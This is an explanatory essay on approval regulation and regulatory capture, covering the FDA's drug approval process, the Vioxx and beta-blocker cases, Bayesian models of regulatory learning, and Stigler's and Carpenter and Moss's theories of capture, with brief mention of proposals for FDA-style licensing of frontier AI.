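# Regulatory capture, firm strategy and consumer confidence in product approval, from medicines to frontier AI

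## What approval regulation is

Approval regulation requires a firm to test a product and lets a government regulator use the results to allow or refuse its release. The best-known example is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it in the United States. Since the early 2000s, political scientists and economists have used mathematical models to study how a regulator learns about products it did not make, what firms choose to submit, and whether approval makes consumers more confident. They also study whether the regulator ends up serving the industry's interests, which scholars call regulatory capture.

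The definition has two linked parts, testing and a veto. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, emphasize that the regulator bases its decision on data from the tests it requires. Many other rules have one part without the other. An entry fee keeps out firms that cannot pay it but yields no information about the product. A disclosure rule makes a firm report what it found but leaves it free to sell. For instance, a 2023 US executive order required AI developers to report certain test results to the government but did not make permission depend on those results. Technical standards describe good testing or design, but a firm can follow them without a regulator ruling on its product. Liability applies through the courts after someone has been harmed. A regime can combine several of these, as drug regulation does.

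Joining the two parts changes how firms behave. A regulator can dictate how a trial should run because the firm cannot sell the product without the result. The regulator usually also wants more evidence than the firm would gather on its own, so the firm tests more. Most of the regime's cost therefore comes from the experiments, not the final decision. Because of patents, new drugs earn more than old ones, so even a profitable company depends on future approvals and has reason to stay on good terms with the regulator.

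The veto need not be total. *Approval Regulation*, a 2009 set of lecture slides by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, treats the power to take products off the market quickly as an approximation to a veto.

### One drug's route through the FDA

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required firms to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, and let the drug go on sale unless the agency objected. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 also required proof that the drug worked, gave the FDA control over human trials, and reversed the default, so that no new drug could go on sale until the agency approved it. *Deadly Overcaution* describes this reversal. Its publisher, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, fiercely opposes the 1962 law, but the legal point is not in dispute.

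A firm first tests a new compound on animals. It then files an investigational new drug application to begin trials in people, which the FDA has 30 days to review, according to Biotility's *Drug Development Overview*, a training guide from the University of Florida. Phase 1 trials test for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers, and typically enroll 20 to 80 people, according to FDA guidance. Phase 2 trials enroll from a few dozen to about 300 patients, and phase 3 trials enroll several hundred to about 3,000. Both phases test whether the drug is safe and whether it works. Merck had given Vioxx, its painkiller for arthritis, to about 5,000 people in trials by the time the FDA made its decision.

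The firm next submits a new drug application, which contains the full reports of the animal and human studies, the drug's composition, the manufacturing methods and a proposed label. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. A physician, a pharmacologist and a chemist then divide the material among them. They often ask for more data, so in practice the decision involves a long exchange with the firm. GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (1980), an audit requested by Congress, examined all 132 applications first submitted in 1975 and found that the FDA had sent 129 of them back for more data at least once.

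The FDA reviewed the painkiller Vioxx faster than most drugs. Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the FDA office that reviews new drugs, told the Senate in 2004 that the agency gave Vioxx a six-month priority review because it seemed to cause fewer stomach ulcers than older painkillers. An outside advisory committee discussed the drug in April 1999, and the FDA approved it in May.

After approving a drug, the FDA can still ask for further trials, collect reports of side effects, change the label or take the drug off the market. Merck later compared Vioxx with another painkiller, naproxen, in an 8,000-patient trial called VIGOR, and the patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks. VIGOR had no placebo group, so Vioxx might have caused heart attacks or naproxen might have prevented them. The FDA added the finding to the label in April 2002. In September 2004, a trial in people at risk of colon polyps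 showed more heart attacks and strokes on Vioxx than on a placebo from the eighteenth month, and Merck withdrew the drug worldwide.

### Two ways to be wrong

Statisticians distinguish two errors in testing a default assumption. For a new drug, the default is that it does not belong on the market. A Type I error is wrongly rejecting that default, which means approving a drug that the regulator should have refused. A Type II error is wrongly keeping it, which means refusing or delaying a drug that the regulator should have approved. More testing before the decision tends to reduce Type I errors, but it adds delay, which is one form of Type II error.

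Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), give Vioxx as their example of a Type I error and cite an FDA memorandum for an estimate of 27,000 to 55,000 deaths. The memorandum's author, an epidemiologist in the agency's drug-safety office, gave the Senate somewhat different figures. Graham (2004), in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, said that his report had estimated nearly 28,000 excess cases of heart attack or sudden cardiac death, not all of them fatal. He thought the number was too low. He applied the risks seen in two Merck trials to Americans' use of the drug and arrived at 88,000 to 139,000 cases, of which 30–40% "probably died". That is about 26,000 to 56,000 deaths, which is very likely where the published range comes from. If so, the published range depends on applying trial results to the whole country and on a rough guess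 at the death rate. Kweder reported that FDA scientists had questioned the design and statistical modelling of Graham's own study, but that criticism does not affect his higher estimate, since he did not use the study to calculate it.

The two also disagreed about what anyone could have known in 1999. Kweder said that the trials before approval showed no added risk of heart attack or stroke; Graham pointed to one early Merck study with a nearly sevenfold increase in heart attacks. This question matters more for blame than for the definition. A Type I error in this sense depends on how good the product really was, so even a careful regulator can commit one if the data are misleading by chance.

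The standard example of a Type II error is the late arrival in the United States of beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs. The delay is well documented, but the number of deaths it caused is not. GAO found that propranolol was available for high blood pressure in Britain more than seven years before it was in the United States. Carpenter and Ting repeat a figure of over 10,000 deaths a year, which they connect with the drug alprenolol, but they warn that it came without a rigorous method and that they knew of no replication. The pharmacologist William Wardell, in *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies?* (1979), attached the number to a different beta-blocker, practolol. He estimated that it would save at least 10,000 lives a year if doctors used it optimally in heart attack patients, but he gave no calculation.

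Practolol is an awkward example for the argument. Abraham and Davis (2006), in *Testing times*, call it the first British drug disaster after thalidomide, the sedative that caused birth defects and prompted the 1962 law. Wardell knew that practolol was toxic but judged the harm small and controllable compared with the benefit. Donald Kennedy, who ran the FDA in the late 1970s, defended the delay, arguing that some beta-blockers might cause tumours and that many patients would take them for years. Firms also account for some of the time that approval takes. In the applications that GAO studied, approval took 20 months on average, and firms spent about three of those fixing deficiencies. The beta-blocker case is good evidence that Type II errors happen and can be large, but the 10,000 figure is not a measurement.

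### How a regulator updates its estimate

A regulator never observes a product's quality directly, so it has to estimate it from trial results. The models describe this as Bayesian updating, in which the regulator starts with a prior belief and revises it as each result arrives. Quality, x, is a number between 0 and 1 that can be thought of as the chance that the drug helps a patient. Carpenter and Ting represent the regulator's belief about x by a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each value is. This distribution is convenient because it works like a record of past trials. A belief equivalent to s successes in n trials has an expected quality of s/n, and each new trial is added to the record. The original n trials need not have taken place; they stand for whatever the regulator already believes, from animal data or from similar drugs.

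With a prior worth 3 successes in 10, expected quality is 0.30. Another success would raise it to 4 in 11, or 0.36, while a failure would lower it to 3 in 11, or 0.27.

The models measure the regulator's uncertainty by the variance of the curve, which is s(n − s) / (n²(n + 1)). A wide curve has a high variance and leaves many values of x plausible.

| Belief, as a record of trials | Expected quality | Variance |
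|---|---|---|
| 3 successes in 10 | 0.300 | 0.0191 |
| the same, after one more success (4 in 11) | 0.364 | 0.0193 |
| the same, after one more failure (3 in 11) | 0.273 | 0.0165 |
| 30 successes in 100 | 0.300 | 0.0021 |
| the same, after one more success (31 in 101) | 0.307 | 0.0021 |

The success raises the variance slightly because it was the less likely result and moves the estimate towards the middle of the scale, where the formula gives higher values. The variance after one more trial averages 0.0174, weighted by the probability of each result, so evidence reduces uncertainty on average but not every time. In the lower rows, a regulator with a prior worth 100 trials expects the same quality as one with a prior worth 10, but a single success barely changes its estimate. Two products can therefore have the same expected quality even though the regulator has much more left to learn about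 one than the other.

The models use an approval standard, k, to turn an estimate of quality into a decision. The regulator gains x − k from approving a product of quality x and nothing from refusing it, so it approves when expected quality is above k. The firm gains x from an approval, minus the cost of trials and the application, so it would release many products that fall short of k.

The firm also knows more at the start, because it has worked with the compound for years. Carpenter and Ting treat this private information as a better starting estimate, not as knowledge of the truth. Suppose the starting estimate for a product is either 3 successes in 10 trials or 2 in 10. The firm knows which, but the regulator knows only that the two are equally likely. One more trial succeeds, which raises the estimate to 4 in 11 (0.364) for the better product and 3 in 11 (0.273) for the weaker one.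 For the regulator, the success also raises the probability that this is the better product to 60%, so its overall estimate is 0.327. If k is 0.33 and the regulator goes by the trial alone, it rejects even the better product, which it would have approved had it known what the firm knew. It may do better by also watching whether the firm submits now or pays for another trial, since that choice can reveal some of what the firm knows.

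### Whom the standard serves

This arithmetic does not determine where k should be. A regulator that serves the public would set it where a product's benefit to users begins to outweigh the harm, while one that serves its own reputation has reason to set it higher. In *Drug Kingpin* (2010), a review of Carpenter's history of the FDA in Issues in Science and Technology, the former agency official Henry Miller argues that approving a harmful drug can end a regulator's career, while delaying a good one usually goes unnoticed. A regulator that serves the industry might set k low. Graham made roughly that charge when he told the Senate that the FDA's drug centre regarded the companies it regulates as its client.

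Inferring a motive from a decision is much harder. The beta-blocker delay could reflect a sincere worry about tumours or an agency's fear of the next scandal. The quick review of Vioxx could equally reflect a wish to spare patients from ulcers or a wish to please Merck. Even strict review can suit large established firms, which know how to deal with the FDA and, unlike newcomers, can spread the cost over many products.

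People proposed approval regulation for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because they feared misuse and wider social harm as the models' abilities grew quickly. In 2023 the emeritus professor Gary Marcus asked Congress for an "FDA-like regulatory regime" that would weigh risks against benefits before large-scale deployment. Carpenter and Ezell report that others wanted licences for developing models or running large data centres. Licences would let officials act before a release rather than after the damage, provided that AI meets the conditions that make approval workable for drugs.

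## What counts as regulatory capture, and how to show it

By the early 1950s, scholars were accusing American regulators of serving the industries they were supposed to control. A favourite example was the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which Congress had created in 1887 to regulate the railroads. In *The Marasmus of the ICC* (1952), the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that an agency stays healthy only while its political supporters outweigh its opponents. The ICC's early support came from farmers and commercial shippers, who had suffered from high and discriminatory rates. After the First World War that support weakened, partly because the commission had ended the worst abuses, and the commission turned to the railroads for support. Their backing helped it gain authority over other carriers and resist control by the president. Huntington thought this dependence was now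 weakening the agency, since the railroads were losing business to trucks and aircraft.

Marver Bernstein's 1955 book on independent commissions also described agencies that drift towards the firms they regulate. Both men drew on an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the ICC's abolition. Olney expected the commission to adopt the railroads' view as it aged. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that the letter records one interested observer's prediction and is not direct evidence of what the commission did.

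### Regulation as something an industry acquires

Huntington had described an agency that lost its original supporters. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler made the bolder claim that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The article became the standard reference on capture, although Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

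An industry can ask the state for cash, barriers against new rivals, measures against substitute products, or help in fixing prices. Stigler expected most industries to prefer barriers to cash, because a subsidy would soon attract new firms to share it. He wrote that quotas on imported oil cost American consumers about $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry equally. But the existing refiners would have had to share the cash with every new refinery. His other examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since it was created in 1938.

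Voters put up with this because each loses little. Learning about an oil quota takes more effort than it is worth to a voter, while the firms that benefit have a strong reason to supply a political party with money and votes.

Stigler's evidence was weaker than his thesis. He compared American states' weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where more of the highways had a good surface, and where railroads carried freight over longer distances and so had less to fear from trucks. These factors accounted for half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. But a legislature that cared only about road damage would also have allowed heavier trucks on better roads, and Stigler attributed that factor to the public's concerns. The comparison suggests that railroads and farmers influenced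 the regulation, but it does not show that they acquired it. In a second study, of when states began to license 11 occupations, only nine of 22 estimated effects were statistically significant, and Stigler conceded that the results were not robust.

Stigler thought that politics gives small firms more weight than the market does. The oil quotas supported this view, since the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest received 3.8%. Later scholars, however, often read his theory as a claim that large firms use regulation against small ones.

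Sam Peltzman, another economist, extended the theory in 1976 to other organised interests, so consumers can also gain something if they organise. He later distinguished the origin of a regulation from its operation. In the essay collection *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, Peltzman observes that industries mostly fought new regulation, including the consumer reforms of the early twentieth century and the safety and environmental rules of the 1970s, but gained influence once the agencies existed. Carpenter adds in the same collection that the drug companies with most to gain from the laws of 1938 and 1962 fought both.

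Deregulation is also hard to explain with the theory. Peltzman sat on a White House committee that in 1971 proposed deregulating trucking and railroads. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, blocked the plan because truckers and their union were frightening members in most districts. As president, Ford revived it, and within five years it was law. The truckers still had at least as much to lose, but inflation had made falling prices politically valuable and the bankrupt railroads were costing Congress billions.

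### A stricter definition

Carpenter and Moss wrote after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, when commentators on the left and right blamed capture with little evidence. In their definition, capture occurs when the regulated industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests. This can happen in the writing of a law or in its application. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore do three things:

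- state what the public interest requires, in a form that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry;
- show that the industry meant to bring this about and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

A firm's motive or benefit does not meet this test, and neither does a bad decision, since regulators can make bad decisions for other reasons. For example, the economist Andrei Shleifer, in the Lancieri and colleagues collection, blames the FDA's pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine on the incentive to be overcautious that Henry Miller described, and sees no role for industry in the pause.

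The standard is very demanding. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to meeting it among American cases, but even there they call proof of the airlines' role elusive. They accept that they may miss real cases by requiring intent, but believe false accusations are currently the more common error.

They also distinguish weak capture from strong. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the value of a regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would do better to abolish the regulation or replace it entirely. Suppose a rule would bring net benefits of $100 million a year if the regulator applied it as the public interest requires. If industry pressure reduces this to $60 million, capture is weak; if the rule ends up costing the public $10 million, capture is strong. The distinction depends on harm,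 not motive, so a regulator that acts wholly for the industry could still be weakly captured if its rules left the public better off than no regulation would. Carpenter uses the terms differently in an essay for ProMarket, a site linked to the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, where he calls capture strong when the industry effectively writes and carries out policy. He puts the FDA's regulation of medical devices at the weak end.

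Stigler was mostly concerned with barriers to entry, but industries often want less regulation. Carpenter and Moss call it **corrosive capture** when firms weaken rules or their enforcement below what the law intended or the public interest requires. In one of their examples, two federal banking agencies decided in the 1990s and early 2000s to override state mortgage laws for the banks they supervised. Carpenter and Moss consider capture plausible in this case, but they do not conclude that the banks brought about the decision.

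**Capture through information** can occur when a subject is so complex that the regulator depends on firms to explain it. For example, an agency that cannot afford its own analysis of a proposed rule may have to accept the industry's account of what the rule would do. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Wallach's review of Carpenter and Moss's book, describes a model of this by the political scientist Nolan McCarty. In the model, firms profit from their expertise, and a legislature may even prefer an agency that sympathises with them. Wallach doubts McCarty's assumption that firms fully understand the social costs of what they do. Drug companies do not, since they too can only estimate a product's quality. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, dependence on a firm's knowledge counts as capture only if the firm deliberately exploits it.

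**Cultural capture** works through officials' assumptions and loyalties. The legal scholar James Kwak argues that regulators come to identify with the people they regulate, defer to those of high status, and avoid conflict with those they meet regularly. His example is American financial regulation before the 2008 crisis. Kwak admits that it is hard to know whether loosening the rules went against the public interest as it could be understood at the time. Carpenter and Moss would count the case as capture only if financial firms had deliberately shaped the regulators' outlook for their own gain at the public's expense.

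### Why gains do not prove capture

Stigler had a much quicker route to a verdict. His argument, in the form that later scholars applied to large firms, runs as follows:

1. Large, established firms gain from a rule.
2. The effects of a rule reveal its true aims.
3. The rule therefore aims to benefit those firms, and they obtained it.

He stated the second premise openly in 1975, writing that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". That deduction works only if nothing except industry influence would produce those effects. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that almost any policy moves income from some people to others, so a researcher who looks for winners will nearly always find them, along with an organisation that represents them.

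The economist Kip Viscusi applied Stigler's reasoning to a federal limit on cotton dust in workplaces. Large firms had stopped asking for changes to the limit once they complied with it, and Viscusi presumed that they now valued it as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that rules also last because of inertia, public support, or American institutions that make any change difficult. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman accepts that a rule can do good on balance and still favour big firms, and he cites the FDA's testing requirements as an example.

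*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) shows that even a regulator with no favourites can give established firms an advantage. The regulator has reviewed more of their products, so it is less uncertain about the next one and can decide sooner. Well-funded firms also tend to be first to offer a treatment for a disease, when patients are pressing hardest for one, and they can better afford to wait for a decision. Capture and neutral regulation can therefore both explain why established firms have an advantage. When they predict the same facts, the two explanations are observationally equivalent, which means an observer cannot use those facts to determine which is right.

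Favouring large firms is only weak evidence of capture if a neutral regulator would do so almost as often as a captured one. Suppose an observer initially sees a 25% chance that a regulator is captured and a 75% chance that it is neutral. If a captured regulator would favour large firms in 90% of cases and a neutral one in 80%, seeing large firms favoured should raise the estimate of capture only to about 27%.

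Carpenter's argument means that a researcher has to look for facts that distinguish between the explanations, and he suggests several. It does not show that capture is rare, and he expects the two processes to reinforce each other where both are present.

| What to examine | If large firms captured the regulator | If the regulator is neutral and learns |
|---|---|---|
| Large firms' advantage, after allowing for how many products each has submitted | Remains | Shrinks, perhaps to nothing |
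| A firm's reputation for safety | No clear prediction | Strongly affects decisions |
| The advantage of the first product for a disease | Depends on how well producers are organised | Depends on how well patients are organised |
| The agency's memory of past reviews | No clear prediction | Affects how much familiar firms gain |

The test in the top row cannot rule out cultural capture. If officials go easy on people they meet often, as Kwak argues, firms that submit many products should also get quicker decisions, whatever their size. A firm's reputation is a better guide, because an official who has merely grown fond of the firm has less reason to become stricter when its products turn out to be dangerous.

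Carpenter points out in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), his chapter in the book he edited with Moss, that an agency and an industry can also agree because of ordinary political representation, or because the public and the industry want the same thing. Statistics rarely rule out all of these explanations, so evidence of intent usually has to come from documents showing who asked for what. Such documents can also disprove a plausible account of capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting. The economist Thomas Hazlett, relying heavily on one magazine, argued that broadcasters had wanted to keep out competitors. Wallach describes how Moss and Jonathan Decker checked a wider record and found that engineers feared interference, manufacturers feared that existing radios would become obsolete, and amateurs did not want to lose frequencies.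 The broadcasters were divided, and some were the strongest supporters of expansion.

### Three hard cases

**A regulator may sincerely share the industry's view.** Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, officials at the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, had taken bribes and excessive gifts from the companies they regulated. But the political scientist Christopher Carrigan found broad public support for putting energy production first, the policy that critics blamed on capture, so the corruption may not have caused it. Similarly, Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer argue that lenient mine-safety enforcement can reflect the election of a pro-business government.

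Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, a view that regulators share with firms counts as capture only if the firms set out to instil it and the public lost as a result. But firms are entitled to persuade regulators, and sometimes they are right. Susan Webb Yackee inferred capture at the Department of Transportation from the industry's heavy participation and consistent success in rule-making. Wallach objects that the data would look the same if businesses had better arguments. Telling the two explanations apart would require examining the arguments, and in particular whether the firms hid evidence that would have changed officials' minds.

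**A regulator may yield to a patient group funded by a drug firm.** Suppose such a group persuades a regulator to approve the firm's drug early. In Peltzman's theory, the patients are another organised interest. They may also be right, if delaying the drug would have been a Type II error. Carpenter notes that the FDA sometimes responds to emotional testimony from patients who believe a drug helped them, and that placebo effects may explain some of what they report. So a regulator can overrate a drug without any scheme by its maker.

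The firm's funding counts as an action, but it does not establish the other elements of capture. The group might have campaigned just as hard without the money, and a single approval is not a repeated pattern. The evidence would be stronger if, across many decisions, funded groups supported weak drugs from their sponsors and ignored equally promising ones from other firms. Capture could still occur without the money, since Carpenter and Moss allow that activists can also capture regulation if they value some outcome much more than the public does.

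**An incumbent may sincerely ask for strict rules that also burden its rivals.** Philip Morris lobbied in the 2000s for the FDA to regulate tobacco, and a 2009 law gave the agency that power. Wallach finds it easy to believe that the company wanted to hinder upstart competitors. Lancieri and colleagues mention Hewlett-Packard, which pushed for tighter environmental rules to raise its rivals' costs. Carpenter and Moss count such lobbying as capture only if the industry *knowingly* pushes policy away from the public interest. By that definition, a firm does not capture its regulator if it sincerely believes in a strict rule, even one that drives smaller firms out, or if its motives are cynical but the public needs the rule.

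This is a reasonable result, but it makes the verdict depend on beliefs that nobody outside the firm can observe, and a firm can believe in a rule while welcoming its effect on competitors. The details of its lobbying are easier to check. A firm that wants safety should accept provisions that raise its own costs and should not object to a cheaper test that protects the public equally well, whereas a firm that wants to keep competitors out has reason to resist both.

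### The dispute over the public interest

All of these verdicts need a benchmark, and people disagree about what it should be. Carpenter and Moss leave open whether the public interest is defined by what democratic majorities repeatedly choose or by cost-benefit analysis. They ask only that anyone alleging capture state and defend a view. In his ProMarket essay, Carpenter suggests using the intent of the laws Congress has passed. This is practical because courts already compare agencies' decisions with legislation, but it cannot detect capture of the legislature itself, and legislatures largely set the truck limits that Stigler studied.

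Karthik Ramanna, a professor of business and public policy, doubts that people will agree on any benchmark. Carpenter had proposed judging tobacco regulation against the evidence on smoking and health, but Ramanna replies, in the Lancieri and colleagues collection, that a lenient official might sincerely believe in smokers' freedom to choose. Wallach argues that someone who calls an agency captured can dismiss its defenders as tools of industry without showing that the policy is bad. His example is the FDA's attempt in the 1990s to regulate tobacco under its existing drug law. One contributor to Carpenter and Moss's book attributes the opposition to capture, but every former chief counsel of the FDA opposed the attempt, and the law might have forced the agency to ban cigarettes. Carpenter himself now has doubts about the word "capture", because critics use it too readily for any outcome they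 dislike.

The objection is strong, and it means that a finding of capture holds only relative to a stated benchmark, but the concept is still useful. In drug approval, much of the disagreement is about the approval standard, k. If a drug's expected quality is 0.35, its approval looks correct to someone who would set k at 0.30 and suspicious to someone who would set it at 0.40. Evidence about the company's lobbying cannot settle their disagreement about k.

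Unequal treatment is easier to establish. If a regulator approves one firm's drug and refuses another's that is equally promising, equally well understood and meets the same need, no single value of the standard k justifies both decisions. People who disagree about the right standard can therefore still agree that something other than the drugs' merits affected the outcome. To show capture, they would then need evidence of what the favoured firm did and why.

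## A regulator that learns and protects its reputation

Approving a dangerous drug may damage a regulator's reputation for years, while delaying a good one annoys the patients and firms who are waiting. Carpenter (2004) models how an agency in this position would behave if it favoured no firm. The agency learns how dangerous a drug is only by continuing to review it, so its main decision is when to stop.

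### Reputation as a motive

Carpenter argues that a good reputation brings an agency public support, protects it from political attack, helps it recruit staff, and persuades politicians to give it more discretion. The FDA's refusal to approve thalidomide, for instance, helped it gain wider powers in the 1962 law. An agency can gain such a reputation without deserving it, since a run of safe drugs could be due to better work by the firms.

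Carpenter developed the idea in *Reputation and Power* (2010), his history of the FDA. In his account, the agency has several audiences, including Congress, the courts, the media, drug companies and patients. According to Henry Miller's review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, these audiences judge whether the agency gets decisions right, has the necessary expertise, follows proper procedure and acts morally. A good reputation supports the agency's power to give firms orders and keep products off the market. It also supports what Carpenter calls conceptual power, the ability to shape the methods and vocabulary of drug development.

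Miller, who spent about 15 years at the FDA, thinks the book offers little insight into what motivates officials. He says they also want bigger budgets and more responsibilities, and sometimes just follow political orders. He gives the example of a dubious female condom that the agency approved after the health secretary said delay was unacceptable. A more general problem is that if an agency has enough audiences, almost any decision can look like an attempt to please one of them. The 2004 model avoids this by counting only one effect on reputation, the harm an approved drug does to the agency's standing, and weighing it against the political benefit of approval.

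### Learning how dangerous a drug is

In this model the regulator already knows how well a drug works. What it has to learn is the drug's danger, μ, meaning the number of people the drug would harm in a given period. During the trials the regulator watches the total harm, H, accumulate:

H(t) = μt + σz(t)

Here t is the time spent in review, z(t) is a random term with mean zero and variance t, and σ measures how noisy the trials are. Harm therefore grows at the rate μ on average, but the total varies randomly around that average. This process, called Brownian motion with drift, approximates a long series of patients, each of whom the drug either harms or does not.

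Before the review, the regulator expects a danger of m, with variance v. By time t, its estimate and its remaining uncertainty are:

estimate = (m/v + H/σ²) / (1/v + t/σ²)

variance S(t) = 1 / (1/v + t/σ²)

The estimate is a weighted average of the prior and the harm rate seen in the trials, H/t. The prior gets a weight of 1/v, so a regulator that starts out confident revises its estimate less. The data get a weight of t/σ², which grows with time and is smaller when the trials are noisy.

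Suppose the prior mean is 10, the prior variance is 4 and the noise variance σ² is 8. By time 2 the trials have produced a total harm of 12, or 6 per period. The estimate is then (2.5 + 1.5) / (0.25 + 0.25) = 8, and the variance is 1/0.5 = 2. The estimate is halfway between 10 and 6 because the prior and the data have equal weight at that point. The variance falls steadily with time whatever the results, unlike in the earlier example with successes and failures.

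### When to stop reviewing

Approval gives the regulator a payoff, A, which reflects pressure from patients and the politicians who listen to them. After that, the drug damages the agency's reputation at the rate μ for ever. If the regulator discounts the future at rate δ, that stream of damage is worth μ/δ at the time of approval. The regulator therefore chooses when to approve so as to maximise the expected value of

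e^(−δt) × (A − estimated μ/δ)

Delay is costly because the first factor shrinks as t grows. If the regulator simply compared costs with benefits, it would approve any drug whose estimated danger was below δA. The optimal rule is stricter. The regulator should approve only when the estimate comes down to a barrier:

barrier(t) = δA − [S(t)² / (2σ²)] × F″

F is the value of the regulator's position if it decides optimally from then on, and F″ measures how sharply that value curves as the estimate changes. The whole deduction is the value of what the regulator would learn by waiting a moment longer. It is largest at the start, when the regulator knows least, then shrinks towards zero, so the barrier approaches δA.

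None of this requires the regulator to dislike risk. It sees no difference between a drug with a danger of exactly 8 and one that is equally likely to have a danger of 4 or 12. It waits for more evidence on the second drug because it can approve later but cannot undo an approval. Suppose approval is worth 9 on the same scale. Approving the uncertain drug now yields 9 − 8 = 1 on average. If one more trial would reveal the true danger, the regulator could wait for the result and approve only if the danger was 4. That yields 9 − 4 = 5 half the time, or 2.5 on average. Even if the delay reduced that by a tenth, waiting would still be worth 2.25. In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Daniel Carpenter on Smart Regulation* (2021), Carpenter described the motive as avoiding uncertainty, as distinct from risk.

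The rule makes quick approvals rare. When a review begins, the estimate is normally above the barrier, the barrier is far below δA, and evidence arrives gradually. The chance of approval at any given moment therefore starts at zero and rises as results come in. It later falls because the drugs still under review are increasingly the ones that look dangerous.

Some drugs never win approval, although the regulator in the model has no option to reject them. If a drug's true danger is above δA, the estimate eventually settles above the barrier. Lucky early results might still get the drug approved, which would be a Type I error, but the review may never end. Similarly, the FDA sends "not approvable" letters but never definitively rejects an application, as GAO noted in a 1995 study. Of the 700 applications that firms submitted from 1987 to 1992, the FDA had approved 390 by May 1995. Among those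 that first received a "not approvable" letter, 43% were later approved.

### The familiarity advantage

Carpenter next lets firms differ in how carefully they design and make drugs, so each firm's products share a component of danger, which is zero for an average firm. For a firm new to the regulator, this component has a variance of 1, so the prior variance of its drug is v + 1. Each approved product adds one unit of information about the firm, and each product without approval adds a fraction of a unit, depending on how much the regulator has learned about that product. After three approved products, the variance of the firm's component is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25.

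If the firm in the example is unknown, the prior variance is 5 instead of 4. The variance at time 2 is then 1/(0.2 + 0.25) = 2.22, compared with 2 for a firm that the regulator knows thoroughly. The number that multiplies F″ in the barrier rises from 0.25 to 0.31, which lowers the barrier, so the estimate has to fall further to reach it. This is why, in Carpenter's Proposition 5, firms with more past submissions should get their approvals sooner than other firms whose products are equally safe. Large firms therefore benefit even when the regulator is neutral, because they submit more.

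The proof has a gap, however, because it considers only how familiarity affects the barrier. Familiarity also affects how far the estimate moves. The regulator is less sure about the unknown firm, so the same good results lower its estimate further, to 7.78 instead of 8. Which effect is larger depends on F″. The following table uses illustrative values of 8 for every firm's F″ and 10.2 for δA.

| Firm | Prior mean | Prior variance | Estimate at time 2 | Barrier at time 2 | Decision |
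|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, average record | 10.0 | 4 | 8.00 | 8.20 | Approve |
| Unknown | 10.0 | 5 | 7.78 | 7.73 | Wait |
| Known, poor record | 10.3 | 4 | 8.15 | 8.20 | Approve |

The known firm wins here even though its drug looks slightly more dangerous. But if F″ is 2 and δA is 8.7, the known firm's barrier is still 8.20 while the unknown firm's rises to 8.08. The regulator then approves both drugs, the unknown firm's by the wider margin. With these trial results, familiarity helps only if F″ is above about 3.8. A neutral regulator can therefore favour the firms it knows, though the proof does not show that it always will. That possibility is enough for Carpenter's argument against inferring capture from those firms' success.

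The table's last row illustrates Corollary 5.1, in which a firm with a poor record still beats an unknown one. The regulator expects this firm's drugs to be 0.3 more dangerous than average. By time 2 the trial data have halved the effect of that record on the estimate, to 0.15, and the higher barrier more than offsets what remains. The firm would still get its approval at time 2 with a record as bad as 0.4. Carpenter's published condition would allow a record of up to 1.9, but it leaves out the unknown firm's lower estimate and the factor F″/(2σ²), which would halve that figure here. The condition is therefore best read as giving the direction of the effect, not its size.

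The corollary applies mainly to quick approvals. Between time 2 and time 6, the gap between the two firms' multipliers of F″ shrinks from 0.059 to 0.007, about a ninth of its original size, while the effect of a poor record on the estimate only halves. So in a long review, the effect of a bad record lasts longer than the benefit of being well known.

### How much depends on the assumptions

In this model, products reach the regulator at a constant rate, whatever it decides. In practice, firms develop fewer drugs when standards tighten, and they choose which ones to submit. Carpenter and Ting later modelled this choice. Carpenter expects the familiarity result to hold even if the worst products never reach the regulator, because more experience would still reduce uncertainty about the rest.

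In the model, the regulator's opinion of a firm also stays fixed during each review. If another of the firm's drugs proved harmful during the review, the regulator would ignore the news until the next application. Carpenter needed this restriction to solve the model, and he admits that it makes the learning less than fully Bayesian. The restriction is odd for a theory about reputations, and it probably matters most when a scandal breaks.

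The assumption that approval is irreversible is easier to defend. Carpenter argues that a recall does not repair the agency's reputation, because it confirms that the approval was a mistake. Vioxx fits this well, since FDA officials had to explain themselves to the Senate even after the drug had left the market. Still, a regulator that could limit the damage by acting quickly would gain less from waiting, so it would approve sooner and its uncertainty about a firm would matter less.

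Real officials do not update their beliefs by formula. Carpenter suggests that the familiarity advantage could survive even if an agency learned much more crudely, for example by remembering only its bad experiences with a firm, as long as each experience made its judgement at least slightly more precise. The result may not hold if officials form a view at the first encounter and interpret everything afterwards to fit it.

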